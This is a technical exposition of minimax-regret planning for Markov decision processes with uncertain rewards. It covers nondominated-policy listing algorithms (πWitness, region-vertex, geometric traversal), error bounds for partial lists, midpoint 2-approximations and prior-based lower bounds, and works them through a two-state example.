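A linear relaxation makes the adversary's problem easier to solve by giving her extra choices, but the planner can also make it easier by removing choices she never needs. Suppose the adversary compares the planner's policy $f$ with some policy $g$ under a reward function $r$. Replacing $g with an optimal policy for $r$ cannot lower $r\cdot g$ and leaves $r\cdot f$ unchanged, so it cannot lower the regret. She therefore needs to consider only policies that are optimal for at least one reward function in the set. Regan and Boutilier call these policies nondominated. A planner who can list them all no longer needs the integer program.

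In the two-state example on the box, "safe" is optimal when $x$ and $y$ are both at most 0.4. Going left is optimal when $x$ is at least 0.4 and at least $y$, and going right is optimal when $y$ is at least 0.4 and at least $x$, so the list has three policies. The definition also covers every randomised policy, because all policies earn exactly 0.4 at $x = y = 0.4$. But a mixture never earns more than the best policy in it, so the deterministic policies are enough. On the equal set, where left and right always have the same reward, "safe" and one of the two turns are enough.

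### The shape of the optimal value

The best achievable value $V(r)$ is piecewise linear and convex because it is the maximum of the policies' values, each of which is linear in $r$. In the example on the box, $V = \max(0.4, x, y)$, which has three flat pieces. Each piece covers the region of the reward set where one nondominated policy is optimal. A dominated policy's value is below $V$ everywhere.

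In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the planner cannot see the current state and acts on a probability distribution over states. The optimal value is also piecewise linear and convex, as a function of that distribution. Two of the listing algorithms described below adapt POMDP methods.

The planner does not need dominated policies either. Xu (2009), in *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, calls a policy efficient if no other policy does strictly better under every reward function in the set, and proves that every efficient policy is optimal for some reward function. His proof uses subgradients and Farkas's lemma, but the minimax theorem gives a shorter one. Suppose a policy $h$ is optimal nowhere in the set. Then $V(r) - r\cdot h$ is positive everywhere, and its minimum is some $c > 0$. Both the set of policies and the reward set are convex and bounded, so

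$$\max_{g \in F} \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; r\cdot(g-h) \;=\; \min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \max_{g \in F} \; r\cdot(g-h) \;=\; c.$$

One policy $g$ therefore beats $h$ by at least $c$ under every reward function. A planner who gives $h$ any weight can lower her regret under every reward function by moving that weight to $g$.

This $g$ may have to be a mixture. Suppose the two-state example had a third turn with reward $(x+y)/2 - 0.1$. Going left, going right and playing safe each fail to beat it somewhere on the box. For example, at $x = 0$, $y = 1$, the new turn earns 0.4 and left earns nothing. But a coin toss between left and right beats the new turn by 0.1 under every reward function, so the new turn is dominated.

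### From a list of policies to minimax regret

Let $\Gamma = \{g_1, \dots, g_N\}$ be the list of nondominated policies. Against a fixed $g_i$, the adversary's best reward function comes from a linear program that maximises $r\cdot(g_i - f)$ subject to $Cr \le d$. Duality turns this maximum into a minimum, as it did for the relaxations, and the planner can then minimise over everything at once:

$$\begin{aligned}
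\min_{f,\,\delta,\,\lambda} \quad & \delta \\
\text{subject to} \quad & d\cdot\lambda_i \le \delta, \\
& C^{\top}\lambda_i = g_i - f, \\
& \lambda_i \ge 0 \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N.
\end{aligned}$$

Two versions of this program differ in how they represent the planner's policy. Xu and Mannor write it as a mixture $f = \sum_j c_j g_j$ of the listed policies, which needs one weight per policy. Regan and Boutilier let $f$ be any valid set of occupancy frequencies, which needs $|S||A|$ variables. Their version is smaller when the list has more than $|S||A|$ policies, which Regan and Boutilier found it usually does.

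Both programs are exact but become very large. With ten states, five actions and an interval for each reward, there are 50 rewards and 100 constraints on them. If the list has 1,000 policies, the program has 100,000 variables in the $\lambda_i$ alone and more than 50,000 constraints.

The list may include some dominated policies without changing the answer. Xu therefore suggests action elimination, which discards any action that cannot be optimal in its state under any reward function in the set. In the two-state example, this would eliminate "safe" if every reward for a turn were at least 0.5. The planner can then list every deterministic policy that uses only the remaining actions. Xu warns that there may still be too many policies.

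Regan and Boutilier avoid the single large program by going back to constraint generation. The master problem stays the same, but a set of small linear programs, one for each listed policy, replaces the integer subproblem:

$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; r\cdot(g_i - f).$$

The largest of the $N$ results is the exact maximum regret of $f$. Each small program is the reward step of alternating optimisation. The alternation can stop below the maximum because it follows one comparison policy at a time, whereas this method tries every policy that some reward makes optimal. For the coin toss on the band, the three programs give 0.4 against "safe" and 0.25 against each turn, so the maximum regret is 0.4. The alternation returned 0.25 from some starting points.

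Regan and Boutilier compared these methods with the integer program on random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions, 20 of each size. Xu and Mannor's program took more than 100 seconds when there were over 1,000 nondominated policies, and the version with occupancy frequencies was only slightly faster. Constraint generation took roughly a tenth as long with small linear programs as with the integer subproblem.

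That comparison concerns computing regret from an existing list of policies. Oh and Kim (2012), in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, found that making the list took most of the total running time with both of the listing algorithms they tested.

### πWitness

Regan and Boutilier's first listing algorithm, πWitness, adapts the Witness algorithm for POMDPs. It starts with the optimal policy for an arbitrary reward function. For each policy on the list, it then considers a small change for each state $s$ and action $a$: if the process starts in $s$, take $a$ once, and then follow the policy as before. Let $f^{s:a}$ be the occupancy frequencies after this change. A linear program looks for a reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list:

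$$\max_{r \in \mathcal{R},\;\eta} \; \eta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \eta \le r\cdot(f^{s:a} - f') \quad \text{for every listed } f'.$$

If the optimal $\eta$ is positive, the reward function is a witness that the list is incomplete. The algorithm solves the ordinary MDP for that reward function, adds the optimal policy to the list, and tries the same change again. When no change to any listed policy has a witness, the list is complete.

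To see why, suppose that for some reward $r$ no listed policy is optimal, and let $f$ be the best listed policy under $r$. By a standard result on policy improvement, some change of this kind makes $f$ better under $r$. The changed policy is then better under $r$ than every listed policy, so the linear program has a positive optimum.

This argument assumes that the process can start in any state, but the two-state example always starts in state 1. Suppose the listed policy plays safe and would turn right if it ever reached state 2, and the rewards are $x = 1$, $y = 0$. Changing only "safe" to "go" lowers the policy's value from 0.4 to 0, and changing only the turn has no effect because the policy never reaches state 2. Making both changes would raise the value to 1, even though neither change raises it alone. Giving state 2 a small starting probability solves the problem, and Regan and Boutilier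 note that their definitions are easy to modify for such cases.

The algorithm solves $N$ ordinary MDPs and at most about $N(|S||A|+1)$ linear programs, so its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem and the length of the finished list. Each linear program has a constraint for every policy found so far, so the searches get slower as the list grows.

### The region-vertex method

In 2011, Regan and Boutilier published a second algorithm, which adapts Hsien-Te Cheng's linear support method for POMDPs. It measures how far an incomplete list $\tilde\Gamma$ falls short of the true optimal value. Let $\tilde V(r)$ be the value of the best listed policy under $r$, and define the error of the list as

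$$\varepsilon = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \; \bigl[V(r) - \tilde V(r)\bigr].$$

Each listed policy is the best on the list in some region of the reward set. This region is a polytope, and $\tilde V$ is linear on it. Since $V$ is convex, $V - \tilde V$ is also convex there, so its maximum over the region occurs at a corner. The algorithm therefore checks only the corners, solving an ordinary MDP at each to get $V$ and subtracting $\tilde V$. The largest difference across all regions is exactly $\varepsilon$. The algorithm then adds the optimal policy for the corner with the largest difference, recomputes the regions and repeats.

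In the two-state example, suppose the list starts with only "safe", which is optimal at $x = y = 0$. The whole box is then one region. At each of the other three corners, the best policy earns 1 and "safe" earns 0.4, so $\varepsilon = 0.6$. If the algorithm picks $x = 1$, $y = 0$, it adds "go, then left", and the line $x = 0.4$ now separates the two regions. At $x = 0$, $y = 1$, the best listed policy still earns only 0.4, so $\varepsilon$ is still 0.6. Adding "go, then right" brings $\varepsilon$ to 0. Adding a policy never raises the error $\varepsilon$, but it can leave it unchanged.

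The planner can stop as soon as $\varepsilon$ is small enough. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of unknown reward parameters. Regan and Boutilier ran both their algorithms to completion on MDPs with 128 states. The region-vertex method was faster than πWitness, but its advantage narrowed when they raised the number of reward dimensions from six to eight.

### Geometric traversal

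Oh and Kim's algorithm moves between neighbouring regions of the reward set, where each region contains the rewards that make a particular policy optimal. A policy is optimal when no action in any state has a higher value than the action the policy takes there. For a fixed policy, these values are linear in the rewards, so at most $|S||A|$ linear inequalities describe its region. The algorithm can compute these inequalities without using the rest of the list.

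For each inequality, the algorithm solves a linear program to find a reward function that lies just across its boundary and satisfies all the other inequalities. It then solves the MDP for the new reward function and adds the optimal policy if it is not already on the list. The regions cover a convex set, so a path through neighbouring regions connects any two of them.

The time spent on each policy does not depend on how many are already listed, so the total running time is linear in the length of the finished list. Oh and Kim report that their algorithm was typically orders of magnitude faster than πWitness on larger problems. However, each step across a boundary has a fixed minimum size, so the algorithm could miss a region thinner than that.

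They also give an approximate version that needs no linear programs. It draws a random straight line through the reward set, collects the optimal policy of each region along the line, and repeats with a new line. Stopping either this version or πWitness early leaves a partial list and no error bound, so only the region-vertex method gives an error bound at every step.

### How many policies there are

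The number of nondominated policies determines whether listing them all is practical. Regan and Boutilier first varied the number of states in MDPs whose states consist of several binary attributes. The reward was the sum of two terms, each depending on one attribute. Going from 4 to 64 states raised the average number of nondominated policies from about 3.5 to 11.3 and the running time of πWitness from 0.06 to 4.9 seconds.

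They then kept the number of states at 64 and varied the number of attributes that affect the reward from one to four. Each row below shows averages over 20 MDPs.

| Reward dimensions | Nondominated policies | πWitness running time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

Regan and Boutilier describe the reward in the first test as two-dimensional, but its 11.3 policies at 64 states do not match the 2.05 in the first row. This is probably because the second test counts two dimensions for each attribute, one for each of its values. The reward in the first test would then have four dimensions, and both the number of policies and the running time agree well with the second row.

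Oh and Kim report much larger numbers for the same nominal dimension. With 64 states, they found an average of 1,252 nondominated policies for three dimensions and 10,697 for four. If they also counted each attribute as one dimension, their three and four dimensions would correspond to six and eight in the table, where the counts are similar. With three dimensions, halving the number of states to 32 lowered the average only to 716.

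These are averages over problems that differ widely. In the eight-dimensional row, the standard deviation is 5,514 policies, nearly as large as the mean, so a planner cannot predict the length of her own list from the dimension alone.

When more rewards are unknown, more policies can be optimal. Suppose $n$ states each offer two actions, and the planner does not know which action has the higher reward in each state. If the states' rewards vary independently, each of the $2^n$ combinations of actions is optimal for some reward function. Xu's proof that computing maximum regret is NP-hard uses an MDP with $n$ two-action states and one unknown quantity per state. When only a few attributes affect the reward, many states share the same unknown parameters, and most of these combinations are never optimal. Regan and Boutilier have no theorem relating the reward dimension to the number of policies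 that can be optimal, and they name this as a question for future work.

### What a partial list guarantees

When there are thousands of nondominated policies, the planner may have to use only some of them. Regan and Boutilier state that if this partial list has error $\varepsilon$, the minimax regret computed from it is never above the true minimax regret and at most $\varepsilon$ below it. The computed policy's true maximum regret is also within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. They don't prove these bounds, but a proof takes only a few lines.

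For any policy $f$, let $\widetilde{\mathrm{MR}}(f)$ be the maximum regret when the adversary may compare $f$ only with policies on the list. Then

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \bigl[V(r) - r\cdot f\bigr], \qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{MR}}(f) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \bigl[\tilde V(r) - r\cdot f\bigr].$$

Since $\tilde V(r) \le V(r) \le \tilde V(r) + \varepsilon$ for every $r$ in the set, it follows that

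$$\widetilde{\mathrm{MR}}(f) \;\le\; \mathrm{MR}(f) \;\le\; \widetilde{\mathrm{MR}}(f) + \varepsilon.$$

This is true for every $f$, so it remains true when the planner minimises each part over $f$. Writing $\widetilde{\mathrm{MMR}}$ for the computed minimax regret, we get

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{MMR}} \;\le\; \mathrm{MMR} \;\le\; \widetilde{\mathrm{MMR}} + \varepsilon,$$

which is the first bound. Now let $\tilde f$ be the policy that attains the computed minimax regret. The inequality for individual policies gives

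$$\mathrm{MR}(\tilde f) \;\le\; \widetilde{\mathrm{MMR}} + \varepsilon \;\le\; \mathrm{MMR} + \varepsilon.$$

The policy is therefore within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, which is a tighter bound than the published $2\varepsilon$. The factor of 2 is unnecessary because the computed value is never above the true one.

In the two-state example, suppose the list contains "safe" and "go, then left" but omits "go, then right". On the box, the planner minimizes her maximum regret against this list by playing safe with probability 0.4 and going left with probability 0.6, which gives a computed minimax regret of 0.24. Her policy has value $0.16 + 0.6x$, so at $x = 0$, $y = 1$ it earns 0.16, while going right would have earned 1. Its true maximum regret is therefore 0.84, compared with 0.6 for always playing safe.

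The same policy is a best reply to this list on all three reward sets, although other policies tie with it on the equal set.

| List without "go, then right" | Box | Band | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computed minimax regret | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Error of the list, $\varepsilon$ | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Computed value plus $\varepsilon$ | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| True maximum regret of the policy | 0.84 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
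| True minimax regret | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

On the box, the upper bound equals the policy's true maximum regret, so the bound would not hold in general with a smaller multiple of $\varepsilon$. On the band, the bound is 0.2 too high because it adds two maxima that occur under different reward functions. The policy's regret against the listed policies reaches 0.24 only when $x$ is 0 or 1, while the list's error reaches 0.5 only when $x$ is between 0.4 and 0.5. On the equal set, the missing policy has the same value as one on the list, so leaving it out introduces no error.

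The computed value is 0.24 in every column, so it doesn't show whether the missing policy matters. A planner who uses a partial list from πWitness or from the approximate traversal knows this value but not $\varepsilon$. To get an upper bound, she can solve the integer subproblem once for her final policy or use a linear relaxation.

### Tests of partial lists

The most important policies should come first so that a partial list is useful. Whenever πWitness finds a new policy, Regan and Boutilier record how much it improves on the list's value at the witness reward function. They then explore changes to the policies with the largest improvements first. In informal experiments, this reduced the list's error much faster than exploring the policies in order of discovery or starting with the newest.

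They tested this version on MDPs with 128 and 256 states, five actions and six reward dimensions, with 30 runs for each size. With 256 states, the relative error in minimax regret was below 0.02 after 500 policies. πWitness took under two hours on average to find them, and computing minimax regret from the list then took less than 0.4 seconds. With 128 states, 300 policies were enough for the same error. The planner needs to make the list only once, and can do so in advance.

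Oh and Kim compared their approximate traversal with πWitness on the problems with 64 states and about 10,700 nondominated policies. The traversal brought the relative error below 5% in 26 seconds, with a list of about 730 policies. πWitness took 243 seconds, but with a list of only 72. The time to compute minimax regret grows linearly with the length of the list, so a planner who will compute it many times may prefer to spend longer making the shorter list.

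Both papers give relative errors for the computed minimax regret, which is a lower bound, and not for the resulting policy's true maximum regret. In the two-state example, the true maximum regret was much further from the optimum than the computed value was.

The region-vertex method provides $\varepsilon$ itself. In Regan and Boutilier's tests on random MDPs, the error fell to well under 1% of its initial value after 500 policies and to nearly 0.1% after 2,000. The initial error is that of an empty list, presumably the highest value that any policy can achieve under any reward function in the set. Minimax regret may be much smaller. If it were 5% of the initial error, for example, an error of 1% of the initial error would be a fifth of the minimax regret.

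### Listing the corners instead

A simpler way to compute minimax regret exactly on these test problems is to list one optimal policy for each corner of the reward set. Every policy reaches its maximum regret at some corner, so this list is enough even if its $\varepsilon$ is above zero.

In the 2010 tests with low-dimensional rewards, each reward parameter had its own interval, so the reward sets were boxes in parameter space. A box with eight parameters has only 256 corners, so the planner could use the method for a finite list of reward functions, solving 256 ordinary MDPs and then one linear program with 256 regret constraints. Xu recommends this method for reward sets with few corners. It should take far less time than the 22 hours that πWitness took on average to list 6,116 policies. In the partial-list tests, the box had six parameters and 64 corners, so a suitable list of at most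 64 policies would have reduced the error in minimax regret to zero.

A list of policies is better when the reward set has many corners. In an MDP with seven states and five actions, an interval for each of the 35 rewards gives a box with about 34 billion corners, but there are at most $5^7 = 78{,}125$ deterministic policies. Constraints that tie several rewards together can also create many corners, even with only a few parameters.

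Reward dimension matters more than the number of states for both methods. Each extra reward parameter doubles the number of corners of a box, while extra states add none. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, increasing the reward dimension from 4 to 8 multiplied the average number of nondominated policies by about 600, while increasing the number of states from 4 to 64 multiplied it by about three. A planner whose MDP has hundreds of states but only a few unknown reward parameters can often compute minimax regret exactly.

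## Bounds from a central reward or a prior over rewards

When there are too many unknown rewards for the planner to list either the policies or the corners of the reward set, she can solve a single ordinary MDP instead. The natural choice sets every unknown reward to the midpoint of its range. If the reward set is symmetric about this central reward, the maximum regret of any policy optimal for it is at most twice the minimax regret, however large the MDP is.

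### Reflecting a reward through the centre

A reward set is symmetric about a point $c$ if it contains the mirror image $2c - r$ of every $r$ in it. All three sets in the two-state example are symmetric about $x = y = 0.5$. The band is symmetric despite the coupling because the limit on the difference between $x$ and $y$ is the same in both directions.

Let $\hat f$ be optimal at $c$, and let $f$ be any other policy. Take any reward function $r$ in the set and a policy $g$ that is optimal for it. The regret of $\hat f$ splits into two parts:

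$$r\cdot(g-\hat f) = r\cdot(g-f) + r\cdot(f-\hat f).$$

The first part is at most $\mathrm{MR}(f)$. To bound the second, let $r' = 2c - r$ be the mirror image of $r$. Then

$$r\cdot(f-\hat f) = 2c\cdot(f-\hat f) + r'\cdot(\hat f-f) \;\le\; r'\cdot(\hat f-f) \;\le\; \mathrm{MR}(f).$$

The first inequality holds because $f$ does no better than $\hat f$ at the centre, so if $\hat f$ does worse than $f$ under some reward function, $f$ does at least as much worse than $\hat f$ under its mirror image. The second holds because $r'$ is in the reward set, so an adversary could choose $r'$ and compare $f$ with $\hat f$. Adding the two parts gives $\mathrm{MR}(\hat f) \le 2\,\mathrm{MR}(f)$ for every $f$, so $\mathrm{MR}(\hat f) \le 2\,\mathrm{MMR}$.

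In the two-state example, "go, then left" is optimal at the centre, where it earns 0.5 and "safe" earns 0.4. The coin toss is also optimal there.

| | Box | Band | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum regret of "go, then left" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Half of that, a lower bound on minimax regret | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Maximum regret of the coin toss | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Exact minimax regret | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

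The maximum regret of going left is exactly twice the minimax regret on the box, so no factor smaller than two would be valid for every symmetric set. The coin toss is the better policy, but halving its maximum regret gives a weaker lower bound. A planner who finds both policies can use the coin toss for the upper bound and going left for the lower bound, and on the box both bounds equal 0.5.

The proof drops the term $2c\cdot(f-\hat f)$. If $f$ is a minimax-regret policy, equality requires this term to be 0, so the factor can be exactly 2 only when $f$ is also optimal at the centre and the solver returned a worse policy from the tie. Even without a tie, the factor can be close to 2. If $y$ ranges over $[0, 0.99]$ instead of $[0,1]$, going left is the only optimal policy at the centre, and its maximum regret is 0.99, while the minimax regret is about 0.497.

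### Where the factor of 2 comes from

*An approximation algorithm for interval data minmax regret combinatorial optimization problems* (Kasperski and Zieliński, 2006) proved the result for selecting a subset of items when each item's cost has its own interval. *A 2-approximation algorithm for interval data minmax regret sequencing problems* (Kasperski and Zieliński, 2008) extended it to scheduling. The earlier theorem did not apply to scheduling because a job's processing time also delays every job after it, so the same uncertain time counts several times in the total.

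Their example has three jobs, and the aim is to minimise the sum of the finishing times. One job takes between 0 and 2 hours, and the other two take 1 hour each. At the midpoint all three take 1 hour, so every order is optimal. Starting with the uncertain job has a maximum regret of 2, because if it takes 2 hours the finishing times add up to 9 instead of the optimal 7. Putting it in the middle has a maximum regret of 1. The factor of 2 comes from a tie at the centre, as it does on the box.

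Conde (2010) proved a more general result in *A 2-approximation for minmax regret problems via a mid-point scenario optimal solution*. Fernández (2010), in *Constant-factor approximation algorithms for the minmax regret problem*, states the theorem for any closed and bounded set of options whose cost is linear in the unknown numbers, provided each number has its own interval. Occupancy frequencies form such a set, so the theorem covers MDPs with box reward sets. Conde (2012) extended the approach to more general uncertainty sets in *On a constant factor approximation for minmax regret problems*.

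The central policy can be deterministic, and the proof compares it with every policy, including randomised ones. On a symmetric reward set, randomising can therefore reduce the smallest maximum regret by at most half. Mastin and colleagues use a pair of linear programs to derive the same limit for selection problems with interval costs, and prove that it cannot be improved.

The factor grows if the reward set is lopsided around $c$. Suppose that for every $r$ in the set, the set also contains $r' = c + (c-r)/s$, the point reached from $c$ by moving directly away from $r$ by $1/s$ of the distance between them. The same proof with this $r'$ then gives a factor of $1+s$, which is 2 when $s = 1$. When $c$ is the average of $K$ separate reward functions, $s = K-1$ always works, so the factor is $K$. *On Scenario Aggregation to Approximate Robust Optimization Problems* (2016) reports the same factor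 for a list of $K$ cost scenarios and notes that it was still the best known guarantee for several problems.

The proof also needs each option's value to be linear in the unknown rewards. That fails if the planner makes some of her choices after learning the rewards, because she then picks whichever continuation is best. *Combinatorial two-stage minmax regret problems under interval uncertainty* (2020) studies such decisions and finds that the midpoint method has no guaranteed approximation factor in general.

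### From a guarantee to a number

The factor of 2 only compares the central policy with the best policy. To get a number in units of reward, the planner still has to evaluate the central policy's maximum regret, which may be the hard part.

In *Minmax Regret Combinatorial Optimization Problems with Ellipsoidal Uncertainty Sets*, Chassein and Goerigk give an extreme case in which a solution that minimises maximum regret is easy to find, but computing its maximum regret is NP-hard. A decision maker may select any subset of items, and each item's cost may be positive or negative. If the uncertainty set is an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the individual costs, the best subset for the central costs minimises maximum regret exactly. She can find this subset by checking the sign of each central cost.

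For an MDP, the planner can compute the maximum regret of the central policy $\hat f$ with the integer subproblem or bound it from above with a linear relaxation. She can also use alternating optimisation to get a lower bound on $\mathrm{MR}(\hat f)$, then halve it to get a lower bound on minimax regret. This halving is not valid for an arbitrary policy. Half of the relaxation's upper bound may not be a lower bound on minimax regret, because $\mathrm{MR}(\hat f)$ may be smaller than that upper bound.

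If the reward ranges are narrow, the planner can bound the central policy's regret without any search. Suppose that every reward is within $\varepsilon$ of its central value throughout the reward set. For any $r$ in the set and any comparison policy $g$,

$$r\cdot(g-\hat f) = c\cdot(g-\hat f) + (r-c)\cdot(g-\hat f) \;\le\; 0 + \varepsilon\sum_{s,a}\bigl(g(s,a)+\hat f(s,a)\bigr) = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

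The last step holds because each policy's occupancy frequencies add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The factor of 2 appears because the errors can favour the comparison policy and hurt the planner's policy at the same time. This width bound does not require symmetry. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, the central policy's regret is at most 2. If rewards run from 0 to 1, the highest possible value is 20, so the regret is at most 10% of that value.

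The two-state example has no discounting, but each policy collects at most one uncertain reward, so the same argument gives a bound of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. This bound is exact for going left on the box. The true values on the band and the equal set are 0.5 and 0.4, so there the bound is at least double the true value.

The planner can often get a tighter bound by solving two MDPs, one with every reward at the top of its range, $r^{\uparrow}$, and one with every reward at the bottom, $r^{\downarrow}$. The optimal policy for $r^{\downarrow}$ earns at least $V(r^{\downarrow})$, and no other policy earns more than $V(r^{\uparrow})$, so its maximum regret is at most $V(r^{\uparrow}) - V(r^{\downarrow})$. This is never larger than the width bound. In the example, this policy is "safe", and the bound is $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$ on all three sets, which equals the policy's exact maximum regret. The bound is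 loose when the two policies are compared under reward functions that could not both be true.

### Lower bounds from a prior

A prior is a probability distribution over the reward set. For bounding minimax regret, it does not need to describe what anyone believes. An average cannot exceed a maximum, so for any prior with average reward $\bar r$,

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[V(r) - r\cdot f\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[V(r)] - \bar r\cdot f.$$

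The planner can make the right-hand side smallest by choosing the best policy for $\bar r$. This gives

$$\mathrm{MMR} \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[V(r)] - V(\bar r).$$

The first term is the expected value if the planner learns the rewards before choosing a policy. The second is the best expected value if she chooses without knowing them. Decision analysts call the difference the expected value of perfect information. If the prior puts weight on $k$ reward functions, computing it requires solving $k+1$ ordinary MDPs and no integer program.

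Chassein and Goerigk (2014), in *A New Bound for the Midpoint Solution in Minmax Regret Optimization*, prove this bound for selection problems and use it to sharpen the factor of 2. Their priors give equal weight to two mirror-image scenarios. In terms of rewards, let $r$ be the reward function at which the central policy has its maximum regret, and let $r'$ be its mirror image. Then $V(r) = r\cdot\hat f + \mathrm{MR}(\hat f)$ and $V(r') \ge r'\cdot\hat f$, so

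$$\tfrac12\bigl[V(r)+V(r')\bigr] - V(c) \;\ge\; \tfrac12\,\mathrm{MR}(\hat f).$$

This proves the factor of 2 again. Some mirrored pair may also give a lower bound higher than half the central policy's maximum regret. Dividing $\mathrm{MR}(\hat f)$ by the best lower bound gives a guarantee, never worse than 2, for the particular problem.

For a shortest path with uncertain road costs, the best mirrored pair is easy to find. Each road has its lowest cost in one scenario and its highest in the other, and each scenario has its own best path. A road on only one of these paths can have its low cost in that path's scenario, while a road on both paths is counted once at its low cost and once at its high cost. Chassein and Goerigk therefore replace every road with a low-cost copy and a high-cost copy, and look for the two paths with the lowest total cost that share no copy, which a standard algorithm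 finds quickly. In an MDP, the best pair is harder to find because occupancy frequencies can be fractions, but any pair the planner tries still gives a valid bound.

On 12 families of randomly generated graphs, the average guarantee for the midpoint path ranged from 1.53 to 1.94. The path's true ratio to the optimum may be lower, since slack in the lower bound accounts for part of each figure. Chassein and Goerigk also used the bound to discard branches in an exact search. On random graphs with 1,500 nodes, the search took 5.8 seconds on average, compared with 224 seconds with an older bound. A commercial integer-programming solver took 6.8 seconds on the same graphs and was much faster than the search on small layered graphs. The search with the new bound is therefore mainly an improvement over the search with the older bound, not over the solver.

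### The best prior is exact

If the planner may randomise, some prior gives a lower bound equal to the minimax regret. Suppose the adversary chooses a prior $\mu$ with average reward $\bar r_\mu$, and the planner chooses $f$. The expected regret, $\mathbb{E}_\mu[V(r)] - \bar r_\mu\cdot f$, is linear in $f$ and linear in $\mu$. Both sides choose from convex sets, so the minimax theorem says that the order in which they choose does not matter:

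$$\mathrm{MMR} = \min_{f\in F}\max_\mu \bigl(\mathbb{E}_\mu[V(r)] - \bar r_\mu\cdot f\bigr) = \max_\mu \bigl(\mathbb{E}_\mu[V(r)] - V(\bar r_\mu)\bigr).$$

The first equality holds because, once $f$ is fixed, the adversary can do no better by randomising over reward functions than by choosing the single best one for her. The table shows the best priors for the two-state example, with reward functions written as $(x,y)$.

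| Reward set | Best prior | Average reward | Value if known | Value if unknown | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, 1/2 each | $(0.5, 0.5)$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Band | $(0,0)$ 7/15; $(1,0.5)$ and $(0.5,1)$, 4/15 each | $(0.4, 0.4)$ | 0.72 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Equal set | $(0,0)$ 3/5; $(1,1)$ 2/5 | $(0.4, 0.4)$ | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.24 |

For the equal set, the optimal value is $\max(0.4, x)$, which is flat up to $x = 0.4$ and then rises to 1. A prior on the two endpoints corresponds to a point on the straight line from $(0, 0.4)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the lower bound is the height of that point above the optimal-value curve. This height is largest at the kink, where it is $0.64 - 0.4 = 0.24$, and is only 0.2 at the centre. A prior whose average is the centre can therefore give a lower bound below the exact value, even though the reward set is symmetric.

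| Lower bound on minimax regret | Box | Band | Equal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.188 | 0.140 | 0.08 |
| Best mirrored pair | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Best prior that averages to the centre | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Best prior | 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The uniform prior gives a weak lower bound because it puts most of its weight on reward functions where knowing the rewards would help little. A planner who wants a high lower bound should put the weight on extreme reward functions that favour different policies.

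Finding the best prior is as hard as computing minimax regret. *A double oracle approach for minmax regret optimization problems with interval data*, by Gilbert and Spanjaard, searches for the best prior in selection problems, so its lower bound is always at least as high as the one from mirrored pairs. But no prior can give a lower bound above the randomised minimax regret, so the highest such bound on the box is 0.5, even though the best deterministic policy has a maximum regret of 0.6.

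The best prior also doesn't always determine which policy the planner should use. On the band, its average reward is $x = y = 0.4$, where every policy earns 0.4, so "Safe" is a best reply to the prior even though its maximum regret is 0.6. With a strictly convex loss, the best reply is unique. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) consider someone who must estimate the probability that the answer to a question is "yes" after seeing one signal, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand. The signal is correct with an unknown probability between 1/2 and 1, and regret is the squared distance between the person's estimate and the one they would give if they knew this probability. Under the worst prior, the signal is equally likely to be useless or perfect. After a "yes" signal, the only best reply is an estimate of 3/4, which is also the minimax-regret estimate.

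### Bracketing the regret of a capacity plan

*Protect the Decision, Not the Disaster* (Sanabria, 2026) bounds regret from above and below using a pool of comparison plans and an after-the-fact optimum. An operator must position ambulances or vehicles before knowing the day's demand and traffic. The probability of each type of day is unknown, but it can differ from the historical frequency only by a limited amount. A plan's expected cost is linear in these probabilities, so they play the role of the reward function. The comparison plan may depend on the probabilities but not on which day occurs.

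To compute a lower bound on the chosen plan's worst-case regret, the operator lists some alternative plans. For each alternative, a linear program finds the probabilities under which the chosen plan falls furthest short of it. The largest of these shortfalls is the lower bound. This corresponds to using a partial list of comparison policies in an MDP.

For the upper bound, the operator calculates how much more the chosen plan costs on each type of day than the cheapest plan for that day. A single linear program then finds the probabilities that maximize the average excess. The result can be too high because the comparison plan can change from day to day. Sanabria shows that it is exact if and only if, under some worst-case probabilities, a single plan is cheapest on every day that can occur. Otherwise it is too high by at most the expected value of perfect information under the worst-case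 probabilities. That quantity bounds the error here because Sanabria's comparison plan must be the same for every day, whereas in the MDP it is a lower bound on regret because the adversary's comparison policy can depend on the rewards.

The cheapest plan for each day must come from the full set of plans, because searching only some of them gives a number that is neither an upper nor a lower bound. If a solver runs out of time, the operator must subtract the solver's proven lower bound on the cheapest cost, not the cost of the best plan found so far.

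In Sanabria's smallest example, an agency divides six units between the east and west banks of a river. Only two ways of dividing them can serve every request. Costs are in minutes of the units' time.

| Plan | Clear day | Eastern storm | Western storm | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 east, 4 west | 288 | 1,026 | 920 | 92.5 |
| 3 east, 3 west | 288 | 656 | 1,160 | 84 |

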